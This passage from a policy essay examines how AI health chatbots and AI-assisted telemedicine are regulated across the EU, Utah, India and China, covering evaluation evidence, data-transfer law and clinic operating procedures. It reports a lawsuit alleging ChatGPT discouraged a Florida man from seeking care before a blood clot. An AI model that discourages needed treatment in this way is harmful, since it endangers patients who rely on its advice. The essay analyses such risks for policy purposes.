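OpenAI reported much better results for a newer model in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians compared these with the models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' answers and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to refer a patient to care. According to the company's automated monitoring, the share of health answers with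 a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months.

This is good evidence that the answers have improved. It does not directly contradict the triage test, because answers can be well written and complete on average and still fail in the few cases where a delay is dangerous. Both tests assess only what the chatbot wrote, but a patient may leave out an important symptom, misread the advice or ignore it, so researchers need to test people and chatbots together.

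*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions of an agent designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Researchers offered the trial to 5,960 American adults in Google's health app. Independent clinicians found the agents' conversations more comprehensive and better suited to each patient, and safety was similarly high in all three groups. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

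Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better than using none. Participants answered the survey straight after the conversation, so it measured how ready they felt but not whether the appointment went better. Most importantly for the legal question, these users were preparing to see a doctor, so a good result is weak evidence about a chatbot that tells users they do not need to see one.

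*SymptomAI* (2026) comes closer to that function. It randomly assigned 13,917 US users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a symptom interview, to test whether a chatbot that asks follow-up questions identifies the cause more accurately than one that lets the user lead. Clinicians judged the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses against lists by other clinicians. One measure was whether the right diagnosis appeared among the first five. That measure suits a tool for finding the cause of symptoms, but it does not show whether the user then went to the right place for care in time.

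There is little evidence on what people do after a chatbot gives them medical advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that patients act on this advice regardless of its quality. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, reports that many people surveyed were willing to use chatbots for self-diagnosis, but that participants in experiments intended to follow a chatbot's advice less often than a physician's. The survey and experimental results both rest largely on stated intentions. A trial that followed users for several weeks and recorded whether they sought care would be far more useful for deciding how strictly to regulate these services.

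### Is it diagnosis in substance?

Critics can argue that a disclaimer does not change what a health chatbot does. They can first point out that the chatbot answers an individual. A leaflet on bladder infections is the same for every reader, whereas the chatbot responds to one woman's pain, temperature and medical history. Most symptom conversations are personal in this way, and connecting medical records makes them more so. OpenAI advertises answers grounded in the user's own information as the main benefit of ChatGPT Health.

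The critics then have to show that the chatbot's answer functions as a diagnosis or triage. Naming the most likely cause of someone's symptoms is hard to describe as anything else, and so is advising her to wait until Monday to see a doctor. OpenAI says physicians helped it improve, among other things, how urgently to encourage a follow-up with a clinician. But many health conversations involve neither diagnosis nor triage. Explaining what a blood test measures, or suggesting questions for an appointment, leaves the decision with the patient and her doctor. This part of the argument therefore applies to some conversations and not others, even within the same service.

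It also matters whether users rely on the chatbot's answer. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 survey by KFF, a health policy organisation, which found that for 41% of people who used AI for health information, a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. For them, the chatbot comes at the point where a triage nurse would. The survey does not show how many followed the chatbot's advice, so critics have good evidence that people rely on chatbots when making this decision, but weaker evidence of the consequences.

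The critics' argument depends on the principle that the law should treat a chatbot according to what it does when that conflicts with its declared purpose, because the risk comes from the advice. A woman with a kidney infection who stays at home because of a chatbot's answer is in the same danger whether the company calls that answer information or a diagnosis. The defenders' best reply is that the label can change how she uses the answer, as a warning on a packet does. That would be persuasive if users read the label and acted differently because of it, which is doubtful when the next screen asks for their symptoms.

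Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports his allegation that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. He argues that it went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals and relies on its terms of service, which exclude diagnosis and treatment. The case concerns GPT-4o, an older model, according to KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026). It will therefore show little about how safe current systems are, though a ruling on the disclaimer could still affect all of them.

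Defenders of these services have three main replies:

- **General information is lawful.** Anyone may publish a medical encyclopedia, and a state that licensed every health explanation would make people less informed. This is a sound reason to protect explanations, but it does not extend easily to an answer about one person's symptoms.
- **Access matters.** Many people have no regular doctor, and a free service at midnight may be the only help available. The argument is strong if the answers are good, as OpenAI's newer results suggest, and it is a reason to test how often the service misses emergencies.
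- **A ban would push people to worse sources.** The European experience supports this in part, since people who cannot use ChatGPT Health go on asking the ordinary chatbot. It is a good objection to prohibition, but weaker against a rule that requires safety tests and leaves the service available.

The critics are right about conversations that name a likely illness or tell a particular person how soon to seek care, but, as the defenders argue, this does not justify banning the services or treating every health conversation as a medical consultation.

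### What a rule based on function would have to define

Such a rule would first need to specify which outputs bring a service within it. The same chatbot could send the woman any of these messages:

| Message | Function | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria cause most bladder infections | General explanation | Outside the rule |
| Here are four questions for your doctor | Visit preparation | Outside the rule |
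| Your symptoms fit a bladder infection | Diagnosis | Inside the rule |
| You can wait until Monday | Triage that reassures | Inside the rule, with the strictest tests |
| With fever and back pain, get care today | Triage that warns | Required, and never a reason by itself to regulate a service |

India's ban may cover a warning to see a doctor but miss a message that only names the illness. If a warning made a company subject to regulation, a cautious lawyer might advise removing it. The last row avoids this problem.

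Lawmakers would also have to decide when a general chatbot counts as a health service. A rule triggered by a single conversation about symptoms would cover every chatbot, while a rule that applied only if the company advertised diagnosis would again depend on declared purpose. A workable test could be whether the company trains, evaluates or markets its system to answer people's questions about their own symptoms. OpenAI would probably meet that test, because it trains its models specifically to improve health conversations and has physicians grade them. A developer that publishes a general model for anyone to download might not, and people could run that model without supervision.

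An average accuracy score can hide missed emergencies, so a performance standard would have to count them separately from unnecessary referrals and set a limit for each. Members of the public would have to take part in the tests, describing symptoms in their own words. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who reports only dizziness. The best response may be one well-chosen question, since one-sided weakness would call for emergency care, while a skipped meal and a quick recovery might need only simple advice. A test that supplied all the facts at the start would not measure whether a chatbot can choose that question.

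Approval would also have to be fast. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and was offering GPT-5.6 Sol to paying users by July. An approval that took a year would apply to a model that most people had stopped using, and Woebot's closure suggests that companies may avoid a slow process. The rule would therefore have to specify which changes require a new test and allow companies to repeat a fixed test quickly.

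Lastly, the rule would have to assign responsibility without forcing users to identify themselves. An app maker may build its service on another company's model, so a regulator needs to know which company must run the tests and report harm. Logs would help injured users prove what the chatbot told them, but compulsory identity checks would drive away some people who use an anonymous service because they are ashamed or afraid. One compromise would be to let users keep a copy of the conversation, with the date and model version, while the company stores a record without their names.

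## One remote consultation under several countries' rules

Keeping the service the same while moving one patient between countries shows which differences come from the law. Suppose a company established in Ireland runs an app that assesses skin. A woman photographs her face and answers questions. The AI system concludes that she has acne and drafts a prescription for tretinoin, a cream that women should not use during pregnancy. A doctor registered in Ireland reads the file and signs the prescription without speaking to her. The company keeps its records on servers in the United States. The woman lives first in Austria, then in Utah, India and China, and pays for the service herself.

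In the table, "settled" means that a rule in force gives a clear answer, "unsettled" means that no rule does or that two rules conflict, and "forbidden" means that a rule prohibits the practice. The top row covers whether the company could leave out the doctor.

| Question | Austria | Utah | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May software make the diagnosis and prescribe alone? | Unsettled: the service may not count as healthcare under EU law | Forbidden without a mitigation agreement | Forbidden on platforms with Indian doctors | Forbidden: software may not take the doctor's place |
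| Who must be licensed, and where? | Settled: a doctor in Ireland is enough | Settled: a doctor licensed in Utah | Settled: a doctor on an Indian register | Settled: a doctor at a licensed Chinese institution |
| Is product approval needed? | Settled: yes, through a notified body | Settled: it is a device, though the FDA does not always enforce its rules | Settled: yes, under device law | Settled: yes, from the national device regulator |
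| May the data leave the country? | Settled for now: yes, with safeguards | Settled: yes, to Ireland | Unsettled: a 2023 law lets the government bar transfers to named countries | Forbidden to keep clinic records only on foreign servers |
| Who pays for an error? | Unsettled: the old product law does not name software | Unsettled: the patient can sue the doctor, but the standard for software is unclear | Unsettled: the law does not adequately cover AI errors | Unsettled: no clear division among clinic, doctor, maker and platform |
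| Where does the patient complain? | Settled: Irish bodies about treatment, the Austrian data authority about privacy | Settled: the state licensing division, about a Utah doctor | Unsettled: a medical council can discipline an Indian doctor but not the company | Unsettled: health authorities supervise Chinese clinics, not a company abroad |

All four places let software help a licensed doctor and treat diagnostic software as a product that needs approval. They all rely on the doctor's signature, but none has settled how carefully the doctor must read the file before signing or who pays when the software is wrong. Even Utah, which has a way to remove the need for a doctor's approval, has used it cautiously. In November 2026, Tanner reported that a licensed practitioner still authorised every request in Doctronic's pilot.

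India and China ban AI prescribing outright, while in Austria the obstacle is the definition of a health professional. This difference matters little to a company that keeps a doctor in the consultation. It matters more which country's doctor the company needs. Austria has to accept the Irish doctor, whereas the other three countries require one of their own.

India and China also restrict the consultation itself. In India, a doctor who has only photographs and written answers may not prescribe tretinoin to a new patient, so the company would need at least a video call. In China, a first visit generally may not continue online at all, however good the AI system is.

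### Three answers that decide most of the outcome

The most important open question is whether software may diagnose the Austrian patient on its own, because the answer would affect the whole EU. If Ireland recognised the company as a health professional, it could invoke the country-of-origin rule in the other 26 member states. The Court of Justice would probably reject that claim, but the company could take on many patients before the ruling.

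Keeping the Irish doctor puts the company in a much safer legal position. A doctor who reads quickly can cover several thousand prescriptions for one salary, but that speed is also the weakness of the arrangement, and Austria has little control over it.

Utah clearly requires a licence, and the company cannot meet that requirement by improving its software. An Irish doctor would first need an American licence, which normally requires American examinations. In practice the company would hire a doctor in Utah. This expense benefits the Utah patient, because a board in her own state can investigate the doctor. The Austrian patient can get foreign care more easily but has to make any complaint abroad.

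The third answer concerns an error that harms the Indian patient. She could probably sue the company in Ireland, because EU rules generally let anyone sue a company where it is based. But the Irish judge would probably have to apply Indian law under EU rules, since the harm occurred in India and the company sold its service there, and would then have to decide a question that Indian courts have not settled. The new EU product liability rules would probably not help her, even though the company is European and its Austrian patients may one day benefit from them. She would also have to pay for a lawsuit on another continent over an error that may have caused only months of unnecessary skin irritation. For minor injuries, that cost probably matters more than which country's law applies.

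### Sending health data out of the EU

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to an EU company's use of personal data wherever its patients live, so the Irish company has to follow it in all four cases. When the Irish company gives records to a hosting company in the United States, it transfers them out of the EU and needs a legal basis for the transfer. A photograph sent straight from a phone in Utah to an American server probably also counts as a transfer, because the Irish company is entrusting it to a firm outside the EU.

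The simplest basis is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. In July 2023 it adopted one for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and publicly commit to its rules. More than 3,700 had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). If the hosting company has joined, the Irish company needs no other transfer tool. Otherwise the Irish company can sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses or use another tool in Article 46 of the GDPR, such as binding rules within a corporate group.

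The framework may not last. The EU's Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors because of American surveillance laws and the lack of judicial remedies. The EU's General Court upheld the new decision in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), but Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, has appealed.

A new objection arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by Max Schrems's privacy group noyb, counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC's independence. Schrems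 brought the two earlier cases, and noyb wants the Commission to withdraw the decision. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data authorities, asked the Commission to review it.

Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments. The Commission's representative added that the ruling does not affect the other transfer tools. She is right that standard clauses do not depend on the FTC, but they bind only the companies that sign them, and the Court of Justice struck down the earlier arrangements largely because of what the American government could do with the data. noyb argues that the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance is independent only under an executive order, which the president can change. If the Court agreed, transfers under the clauses would be vulnerable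 too. A cautious company would plan to keep its European patients' records in the EU.

### American and Chinese limits on health data

The United States restricts exports of health data to protect national security. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) explains the rule, most of which took effect on 8 April 2025. The rule limits access to Americans' sensitive data by six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies at least half owned by those countries or their companies, and people who work for them or live mainly in those countries.

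The limits apply to health data when the records cover more than 10,000 US persons, even if the records are encrypted or stripped of names, according to the excerpt of the regulation in ReadRegs' *Title 28*. Above that number, a US person may not sell the data, or license access to them, to anyone in these groups. Contracts with suppliers and employees are lawful only if they meet certain conditions. The American law firm WNJ lists federal cybersecurity requirements among these conditions in *Avoid the October Surprise*. Baird Holm, also a law firm, expects in *Department of Justice DOJ Data Security Program* that most health care organisations will encounter the rule through such contracts, for example when they buy cloud storage in a data centre in one of the six countries.

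Ireland is not one of the six countries on the list, so the woman in Utah can send her photographs to the Irish company. The rule would apply if the company had an American subsidiary with 10,000 patients and that subsidiary hired engineers in Shanghai to maintain the image model. If an American clinic sold patient records to the Irish company, the contract would have to forbid resale to the six countries, and the clinic would have to report suspected breaches of that ban within 14 days.

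China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 regulates data exports and treats medical information as sensitive. The woman in China must give separate consent before her data go abroad. The company then needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, a standard contract filed with the authorities, or certification by an approved body. Rules from 2024 require the assessment once a company has exported sensitive data on 10,000 people in a calendar year. Smaller exporters can use the contract or certification.

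The 2024 rules exempt transfers that are necessary for a contract with the individual, such as those for cross-border shopping and hotel bookings. A patient who orders a consultation from Ireland could argue that the exemption covers her photographs, although healthcare is not among the rules' examples. A lawful service would need a Chinese medical institution anyway, and trial rules from 2014 forbid such institutions from storing patient information on foreign servers. The company could therefore send copies abroad under the export rules, but it could not keep the only record in the United States.

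These rules would make a single worldwide patient database hard to run. The company would do better to keep separate databases in the EU, the United States and China, although that would make it harder to find a mistake that affects patients everywhere. It could reduce that problem by testing the same software version in each place and sharing only the error counts, which are far less sensitive than photographs.

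### What the European Health Data Space changes

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is an EU regulation on electronic health records that entered into force in March 2025. It gives patients more control over their records and requires member states to exchange them through a network called MyHealth@EU. It also regulates record software and the reuse of health data for purposes such as research. The Commission's health department sets out the timetable in DG SANTE's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026):

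| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Member states must have named digital health authorities and national contact points |
| March 2029 | Exchange of patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and pharmacies' dispensing records; reuse of most kinds of data |
| March 2031 | Exchange of medical images, test results and discharge reports; reuse of the remaining kinds, such as genetic data |
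| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the network for reuse |

Some countries already exchange records voluntarily. *Telemedicine and the European Health Data Space* (Carradinha, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 of them, including Ireland but not Austria. The Commission adopted detailed rules for the compulsory network in September 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2083 av 18. september 2026 om MyHealth@EU* (2026) reproduces part of them. A country's contact point must pass technical tests and a compliance check before it starts, unless it has already passed the check for the voluntary network.

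The main benefit for the Austrian patient would be a better medical history. The Irish doctor currently knows only what the patient reports. From 2029 a patient summary could show her allergies, current medicines and pregnancy history, which is relevant to tretinoin. It would not show every new pregnancy, and patients may hide parts of their records from health professionals, so the company would still have to ask her.

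The prescription would also be easier to use in another country. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, pharmacies will have to accept electronic prescriptions from other member states that meet the conditions of the 2011 directive on cross-border care. The EHDS uses that directive's definition of a prescription, so it does not extend to prescriptions that software issues without a doctor.

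The regulation does little to settle who may provide telemedicine. Article 24 allows, but does not require, member states to offer extra services through the network to facilitate it, and the preamble leaves them to regulate telemedicine. Patients will be able to complain to a digital health authority about the handling of their records, but will still have to take complaints about a wrong diagnosis elsewhere. The digital health authorities must cooperate across borders.

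The EHDS could make it harder for the company to use its American servers. Article 86 allows national laws that require healthcare providers to store these records in the EU, and Article 90 lets member states add their own limits on transfers of health data to other countries. A company that satisfies the GDPR today could face a stricter rule later. If Austria and Ireland chose different rules, it could be unclear which applied to a doctor in Ireland treating a patient in Austria.

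Carradinha and colleagues conclude that integration with the European Health Data Space (EHDS) has helped build trust in telemedicine. That conclusion is premature, because the EHDS duties to exchange records do not begin until 2029. Their evidence comes from pilots and the voluntary network, and some of them work for a Portuguese government body that provides digital health services.

### Services withheld and markets skipped

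The best-documented effect of differing rules is that companies withhold services, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Health in Europe. OpenAI's eligibility lists show that the service is missing there but don't give the reason, so it is unclear from this example how much of the delay the law caused.

The claim that companies skip small markets has weaker support. Brian Anderson's warning about smaller states is a forecast, his organisation promotes common standards, and he gave Tanner no example of a company skipping a state. His reasoning is plausible, since studying a state's law costs about the same whether the state has 600,000 residents or 39 million. But a company can often reuse work it did for other states, and a small state with permissive rules can attract companies, as Utah has.

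### Local partners and advice between doctors

DrSmile worked with dentists in Austria, and Synyi opened its Saudi clinic with a local hospital group. The law is only one possible reason for these partnerships, because someone also had to be there to scan the jaw and take the blood samples. According to *Cross border telemedicine* (McCarthy, 2022), written by a lawyer at an insurance group, a remote doctor may recommend a test or medicine that the patient can get only through a local doctor, and few local doctors will order it merely because a stranger advised it. Such cases would require local partners even if every country had the same laws.

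Since the DrSmile judgment, EU law partly discourages partnerships. *Telemedicine and cross border healthcare after CJEU Case C-115/24*, from the international law firm network unyer, warns that only fully remote treatment can rely on the country-of-origin rule. This is somewhat too broad, because the Court allowed the remote part of a mixed treatment to keep its own status. But every examination in Austria falls under Austrian rules, which gives the Irish company a legal reason to judge a doubtful mole from a photograph when a local examination would be safer.

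A foreign doctor who cannot treat a patient directly can instead give a second opinion to the patient's own doctor. McCarthy gives the example of a specialist who tells doctors in a remote region how to manage a rare disease. The local doctor remains responsible for the decision, which avoids most licensing problems. But this doesn't help patients who have no doctor, and McCarthy considers it unclear who is liable if the local doctor follows bad advice. Her article is an informed opinion based on practice and gives no figures on how often this happens.

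Yeboah adds in *Cross-Border Telemedicine in the EU* that providers often rely on improvised contracts to settle liability, and that reimbursement rules written for patients who travel rarely fit virtual care. Her post draws on doctoral research in EU law and likewise gives no count of patients or services affected.

### What researchers have measured

The available figures mostly concern whether remote care works across borders. Carradinha and colleagues describe a study in which a travel clinic in Barcelona gave 449 travellers an app for chatting with its doctors. Thirteen per cent used the chat, mainly for mild problems such as diarrhoea, skin conditions and fever. The doctors handled 90% of these cases without sending the traveller to a local doctor.

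That result is encouraging for a skin service, but only about 58 people used the chat, and the clinic could examine its patients when they came home. If a ban on treating people abroad had stopped the Spanish doctors from replying, about 50 travellers with mostly minor complaints would have had to find a foreign clinic or manage alone.

Measuring the effect of the law itself would require comparing conditions before and after a rule changed. For the DrSmile judgment, researchers could compare how many foreign telemedicine services accepted Austrian patients before September 2025 with how many do now. In the United States, where the pandemic exception that let doctors treat patients in any state has lapsed, insurance records could show how many patients then lost a remote doctor and whether they found a local one.

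## What standard operating procedures would need to cover

The law does not specify how carefully a doctor must read a file before signing it, so a clinic that offers AI telemedicine needs a standard operating procedure that does. The procedure also needs to state how soon someone must call a patient whom the software cannot assess, and what to do if that patient stops replying. Otherwise, these decisions are left to whoever is on shift.

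### Failures of procedure in human telemedicine

*Secure–Privacy–Ethical–Legal Governance Framework for Triage-Centric Telemedicine Workflows* (Hemalatha, Karthi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 research articles and 18 policy and legal documents from 2019 to 2025. It uses "triage" for every decision from the patient's login to the pharmacy's release of the medicine. Its main finding is that most regulations and guidelines do not tie duties to particular steps of this process. The documents treat doctors, pharmacies, platforms and regulators separately, and few help someone investigating a violation trace who did what. The review also found weak controls on staff who misuse records and on the reuse of patient data.

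The survey is imprecise. Its text gives 52 included studies but a table gives 42, and its abstract names three gaps but the body names four. To address the gaps, it proposes an eight-step workflow that assigns each step an actor, an action and a legal requirement. The workflow is useful on security, but it does not specify which questions the system must ask, when the system must stop or how fast a doctor must respond. It also has the platform classify the patient's complaint before the patient has consented to anything. The survey tests the workflow only on its own scenarios.

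Singapore had a more serious failure, in a licensed service with qualified doctors. The Ministry of Health (2024) reported in *MaNaDr Clinic Instructed to Stop Provision of Outpatient Medical Services via Teleconsultation* that more than 100,000 of the clinic's video consultations in one sampled month lasted a minute or less, the shortest one second. More than 1,500 patients received medical certificates, which excuse people from work, on five or more occasions that month, and one patient received 19. Some case notes were almost empty, while others contained more detail than a doctor could have gathered in the time.

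Two months later, the ministry referred 41 doctors to the Singapore Medical Council, according to *Regulatory Action Against MaNaDr Clinic and Doctors Involved In Potential Professional Misconduct* (2024). Thirteen of them had public-sector jobs, and most of those had taken the calls while on duty there. By January 2025 the clinic had lost its licence. The ministry told parliament in *Inappropriate Telemedicine Practices* (2025) that it had investigated eight providers, for lapses such as prescribing without a proper assessment and skipping the video call for first-time patients. It had concluded two other cases, one with a short suspension and one with a stern warning.

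The ministry blamed an entrenched disregard for standards at MaNaDr, so a better document alone would probably not have prevented this. MaNaDr responded by requiring a call to last at least a minute before the doctor can issue a certificate. In *Clarifications on Claims Made by MaNaDr*, the ministry replied that a consultation's length should match the patient's needs. A minimum length is easy to check, but a doctor can meet it by leaving the call open. An SOP should instead specify what must happen in every consultation and use duration as a warning sign for auditors. In an AI service, the equivalent measure is how long the doctor has the file open before signing.

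### Whom the service may treat

The first clause sets the scope by listing the complaints and patients the clinic accepts and excluding everyone else by default. An online service for bladder infections might accept women aged 18 to 65 who are not pregnant and have no kidney disease. *Evaluation of a Collaborative Telehealth Model for Eye Care* (Chen, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 people who worked on a telehealth service in Western Australia agreed that patients with an uncertain diagnosis were best seen in person, and found telehealth suitable for known chronic conditions such as glaucoma. Without a written scope, an AI service can expand unnoticed, because a language model will also answer a question about chest pain from a woman who came about her bladder. The clause therefore has to cover a second complaint raised during a chat.

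The next step is to check the patient's identity and location. *From COVID-19 Pandemic to Patient Safety* (De Micco, Fineschi and colleagues, 2022) lists misidentification among the main risks of telemedicine. A doctor who opens the wrong record may read the wrong allergies. A one-time password shows only that somebody holds the patient's phone, so the clinic has to specify which identity document it accepts and what staff do when the check fails.

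At every consultation, the patient's location determines which licence the doctor needs and where an ambulance must go. The country or state is enough to determine the licence, but sending an ambulance requires a street address. Hemalatha and colleagues describe a psychiatrist, licensed only in Colorado, who prescribed an antidepressant online for a Californian without examining the patient in person. After the patient's suicide, a court convicted the psychiatrist of practising without a licence.

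The consent clause should cover more than data protection. De Micco and colleagues propose that doctors explain how they prescribe, what may fail technically, how the emergency plan works and when an in-person visit will replace remote care. An AI service also has to explain which decisions the software makes, whether a doctor sees the case before or after the patient gets the answer, and how to reach a person. Without this information, consent may not be valid for the new part of the care. Even full consent has limits, because a patient with no other doctor within reach has little real choice.

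### What the system has to know before it answers

A clause on minimum history and images lists the facts the system must have before it may give an answer. For a bladder infection, these would include pregnancy, fever, back pain, allergies, current medicines and earlier infections. "I don't know" should count as a missing answer. Otherwise the software may assume the patient is typical and prescribe based on facts that are wrong for that patient.

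The clinic also has to decide whose answers it accepts. Relatives often speak for elderly patients, and De Micco and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which caregivers contributed to 20.4% of adverse events in home care. The system should record who is answering and ask the patient to confirm the main points where possible.

For photographs, the clause sets the number, angle, sharpness and lighting. Even a clear image can be insufficient. In the Western Australian service, some optometrists sent the eye specialist a screenshot of a retinal scan, although scrolling through the whole series gives much more information. The required images therefore have to depend on the diagnosis the doctor is trying to exclude.

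#### When the system is unsure

The next clause sets a confidence threshold, below which the system must abstain and pass the case to a clinician. The threshold works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 95% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence. If it is right in only 80% of them, it will keep prescribing in cases it should have passed to a clinician.

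LaRocco and colleagues asked their 136 American prescribers about such a mechanism, and 67.4% chose the strongest answer available, that they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without it. The respondents also compared the patient safety of two agents with that of an agent that never escalates, on a scale where 3 meant "about the same". The agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and the agent with uncalibrated escalation 2.06. The respondents apparently considered an unreliable safety mechanism worse than none, which makes sense if doctors relax because they expect the system to flag hard cases.

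No single option for who should set the threshold received a majority. Regulators, independent clinical boards and similar bodies together received 59.5% of the answers, and the AI company received only 5.3%. A clinic that accepts its supplier's default setting would be letting the company set the threshold, which very few of these prescribers wanted.

The paper distinguishes two reasons for low confidence. Several drugs may be defensible without the evidence favouring one (aleatoric uncertainty), or the patient may be unlike those in the training data (epistemic uncertainty). In the first case, 71.0% of respondents wanted to see the competing options with the system's confidence in each. In the second, that share fell to 36.9%, while 46.9% wanted only the patient's data and no recommendation. The paper favours hiding the recommendation in the second case, because a tired doctor may follow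 a suggestion that has no sound basis. This was the most common preference in the survey, but not a majority.

The researchers also asked who would be responsible if a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI agent had newly prescribed. In all four versions of the scenario, respondents on average held organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than the clinician and the patient. The difference was smallest when the system had reported low confidence and escalated the case, and the clinician had agreed with it. Respondents blamed the patient least in every version, although they had been told that the patient had consented. A clinic should not expect its own doctors to see a signed consent form as shifting responsibility to the patient.

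The sample came mostly from one university hospital system, and three-quarters of the respondents were physicians. Some bias against AI is likely, according to the paper. The survey also did not test whether clinicians would accept responsibility for an escalated case if they had little time to review it, which is likely in a busy online clinic. The 67.4% who regarded escalation as necessary might still not accept AI prescribing, even with escalation in place.

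One objection is that confidence estimates may be unstable in real clinics, where both kinds of uncertainty often occur in the same patient, so a narrow scope and cautious design might protect patients better than a threshold. That is a good reason not to rely on the threshold alone. A clinic can approximate the second kind without any mathematics by excluding groups that its test data barely covered, such as women over 80.

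The procedures would need hard stops, which are rules that end the chat however confident the system is. If a patient reports fever with back pain, the system stops even if it is sure she has a simple infection. In Utah, Legion Health's system must also escalate immediately if it detects severe side effects or the patient asks for a person. Hard stops are safest as ordinary code that checks the answers outside the language model, where a patient's arguments cannot override them. The clinic should also decide what happens when a patient withdraws an answer. If she reports a fever and then changes it to "no fever" after seeing that the chat has ended, the stop should remain until a clinician has spoken to her.

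### Getting a person involved in time

An escalation clause without a time limit can leave a patient in a queue overnight. The clinic has to specify who takes over, how many minutes they have at each level of urgency, and what to tell the patient while she waits. It also needs a fallback. For example, if no clinician has opened the file after an hour, the system could direct her to same-day care and give her the nearest address.

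The time limit is realistic only if the clinic has enough staff. Doctronic's system declined to renew 28% of prescriptions in its first months. If a service with 1,000 requests a day referred the same share to its doctors, they would have 280 cases to review. At five minutes each, that is more than 23 hours of work a day, enough for about three full-time doctors. A clinic that had planned for only one doctor would face daily pressure to loosen the threshold or sign off on cases faster.

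Emergencies need a separate clause because the clinician is not with the patient. A doctor in Ireland who dials 112, the European emergency number, reaches the Irish emergency services, not those near a patient in Austria. The clinic therefore needs a direct number for the emergency service in every area it covers. Before asking any medical questions, it should collect the patient's address, a callback number and, if the patient agrees, a second contact, since a patient who is losing consciousness cannot type them. Staff also need a written rule for when a patient reports chest pain and then stops replying, because the software may otherwise close the chat as abandoned.

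After the consultation, the clinic hands the case over to local care. De Micco and colleagues follow the World Medical Association in holding that the patient's primary care physician is responsible for coordinating care with the remote team. The clause should list what the clinic sends: the complaint, the findings, the medicine and dose, what should happen if the patient does not improve, and who checks on her. A family doctor who never hears about the antibiotic may prescribe something that interacts with it. Many patients of online clinics have no family doctor. In Utah, for example, 22.1% of adults have no primary care provider. The clinic has to follow up with these patients itself, and it should tell them so before treatment starts.

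### Prescriptions and records

The clause on prescribing limits needs more than a formulary. MaNaDr's certificates show the need to count what each patient receives over a month, and an American case shows the same need for drugs. According to Hogan Lovells' *Virtual care, real rules*, prosecutors charged a California telehealth company with illegally distributing more than 40 million pills of the stimulant Adderall, and alleged that it had bypassed proper evaluation of patients. If Adderall had been on the formulary, a formulary check would not have flagged any of those pills. The clinic therefore has to cap the dose, the quantity, the number of repeats and the total for each patient, and raise an alert when one doctor's volume rises sharply.

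Commercial influence is another reason to write the limits down. Some prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey feared that drug companies or the owners of AI platforms would steer recommendations. The SOP should name who may change the formulary, require them to declare payments from industry, and forbid pay that rises with the number of prescriptions.

Records must be detailed enough to reconstruct an individual decision. LaRocco and colleagues distinguish general documentation of how a model performed before release from a trace of why it made a particular recommendation. An injured patient usually needs the trace. The clinic should keep the patient's own words and images, the model version, the reported confidence, any rule that was triggered, and the time at which the doctor opened and signed the file. It should also mark the parts of the note that were written by software. MaNaDr,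 a service run by human doctors, produced implausibly detailed notes, and generative AI can now write a complete, fluent note of a consultation that barely took place.

### Changes, incidents and suspension

Most evidence that a system is safe applies to only one version of it. If the supplier replaces the underlying language model, the old confidence threshold may no longer be suitable, and doctors may learn of the change only from odd results. The clause on model updates should require the supplier to give notice, the clinic to run a fixed set of test cases that includes its own past mistakes, and a named clinician to approve the release. It should also require that the old version be kept available in case it needs to be restored. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires some of the groundwork, such as software integrity checks and separate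 systems for testing and live use. After a major change, doctors should go back to reviewing cases before patients receive the results.

The incident clause defines what staff report, to whom and how quickly. Doctronic has to report adverse outcomes of which it "becomes aware", but a company that never contacts its patients will learn of few. For bladder infections, the clinic could ask every patient three days later whether she is better and whether she has seen another doctor. Patients who do not answer deserve particular attention, because some may be in hospital.

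A suspension clause states who may switch the system off and what triggers a suspension. Utah's medical board and state officials disagreed over whether to suspend Doctronic's pilot after it had begun, partly because they judged the same risk differently. Agreeing on an error limit in advance would narrow such disputes. Suppose the clinic has promised no more than one serious error per 1,000 cases. At that rate, two or more serious errors in the first 250 cases would occur by chance less than 3% of the time, so an automatic pause after the second would be reasonable. Any clinician on duty should be able to stop the system alone, but restarting it should require a group that includes someone with no financial interest in the result. The clause must also say what happens to patients who are in the middle of a consultation when the system stops.

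### How much a clean review proves

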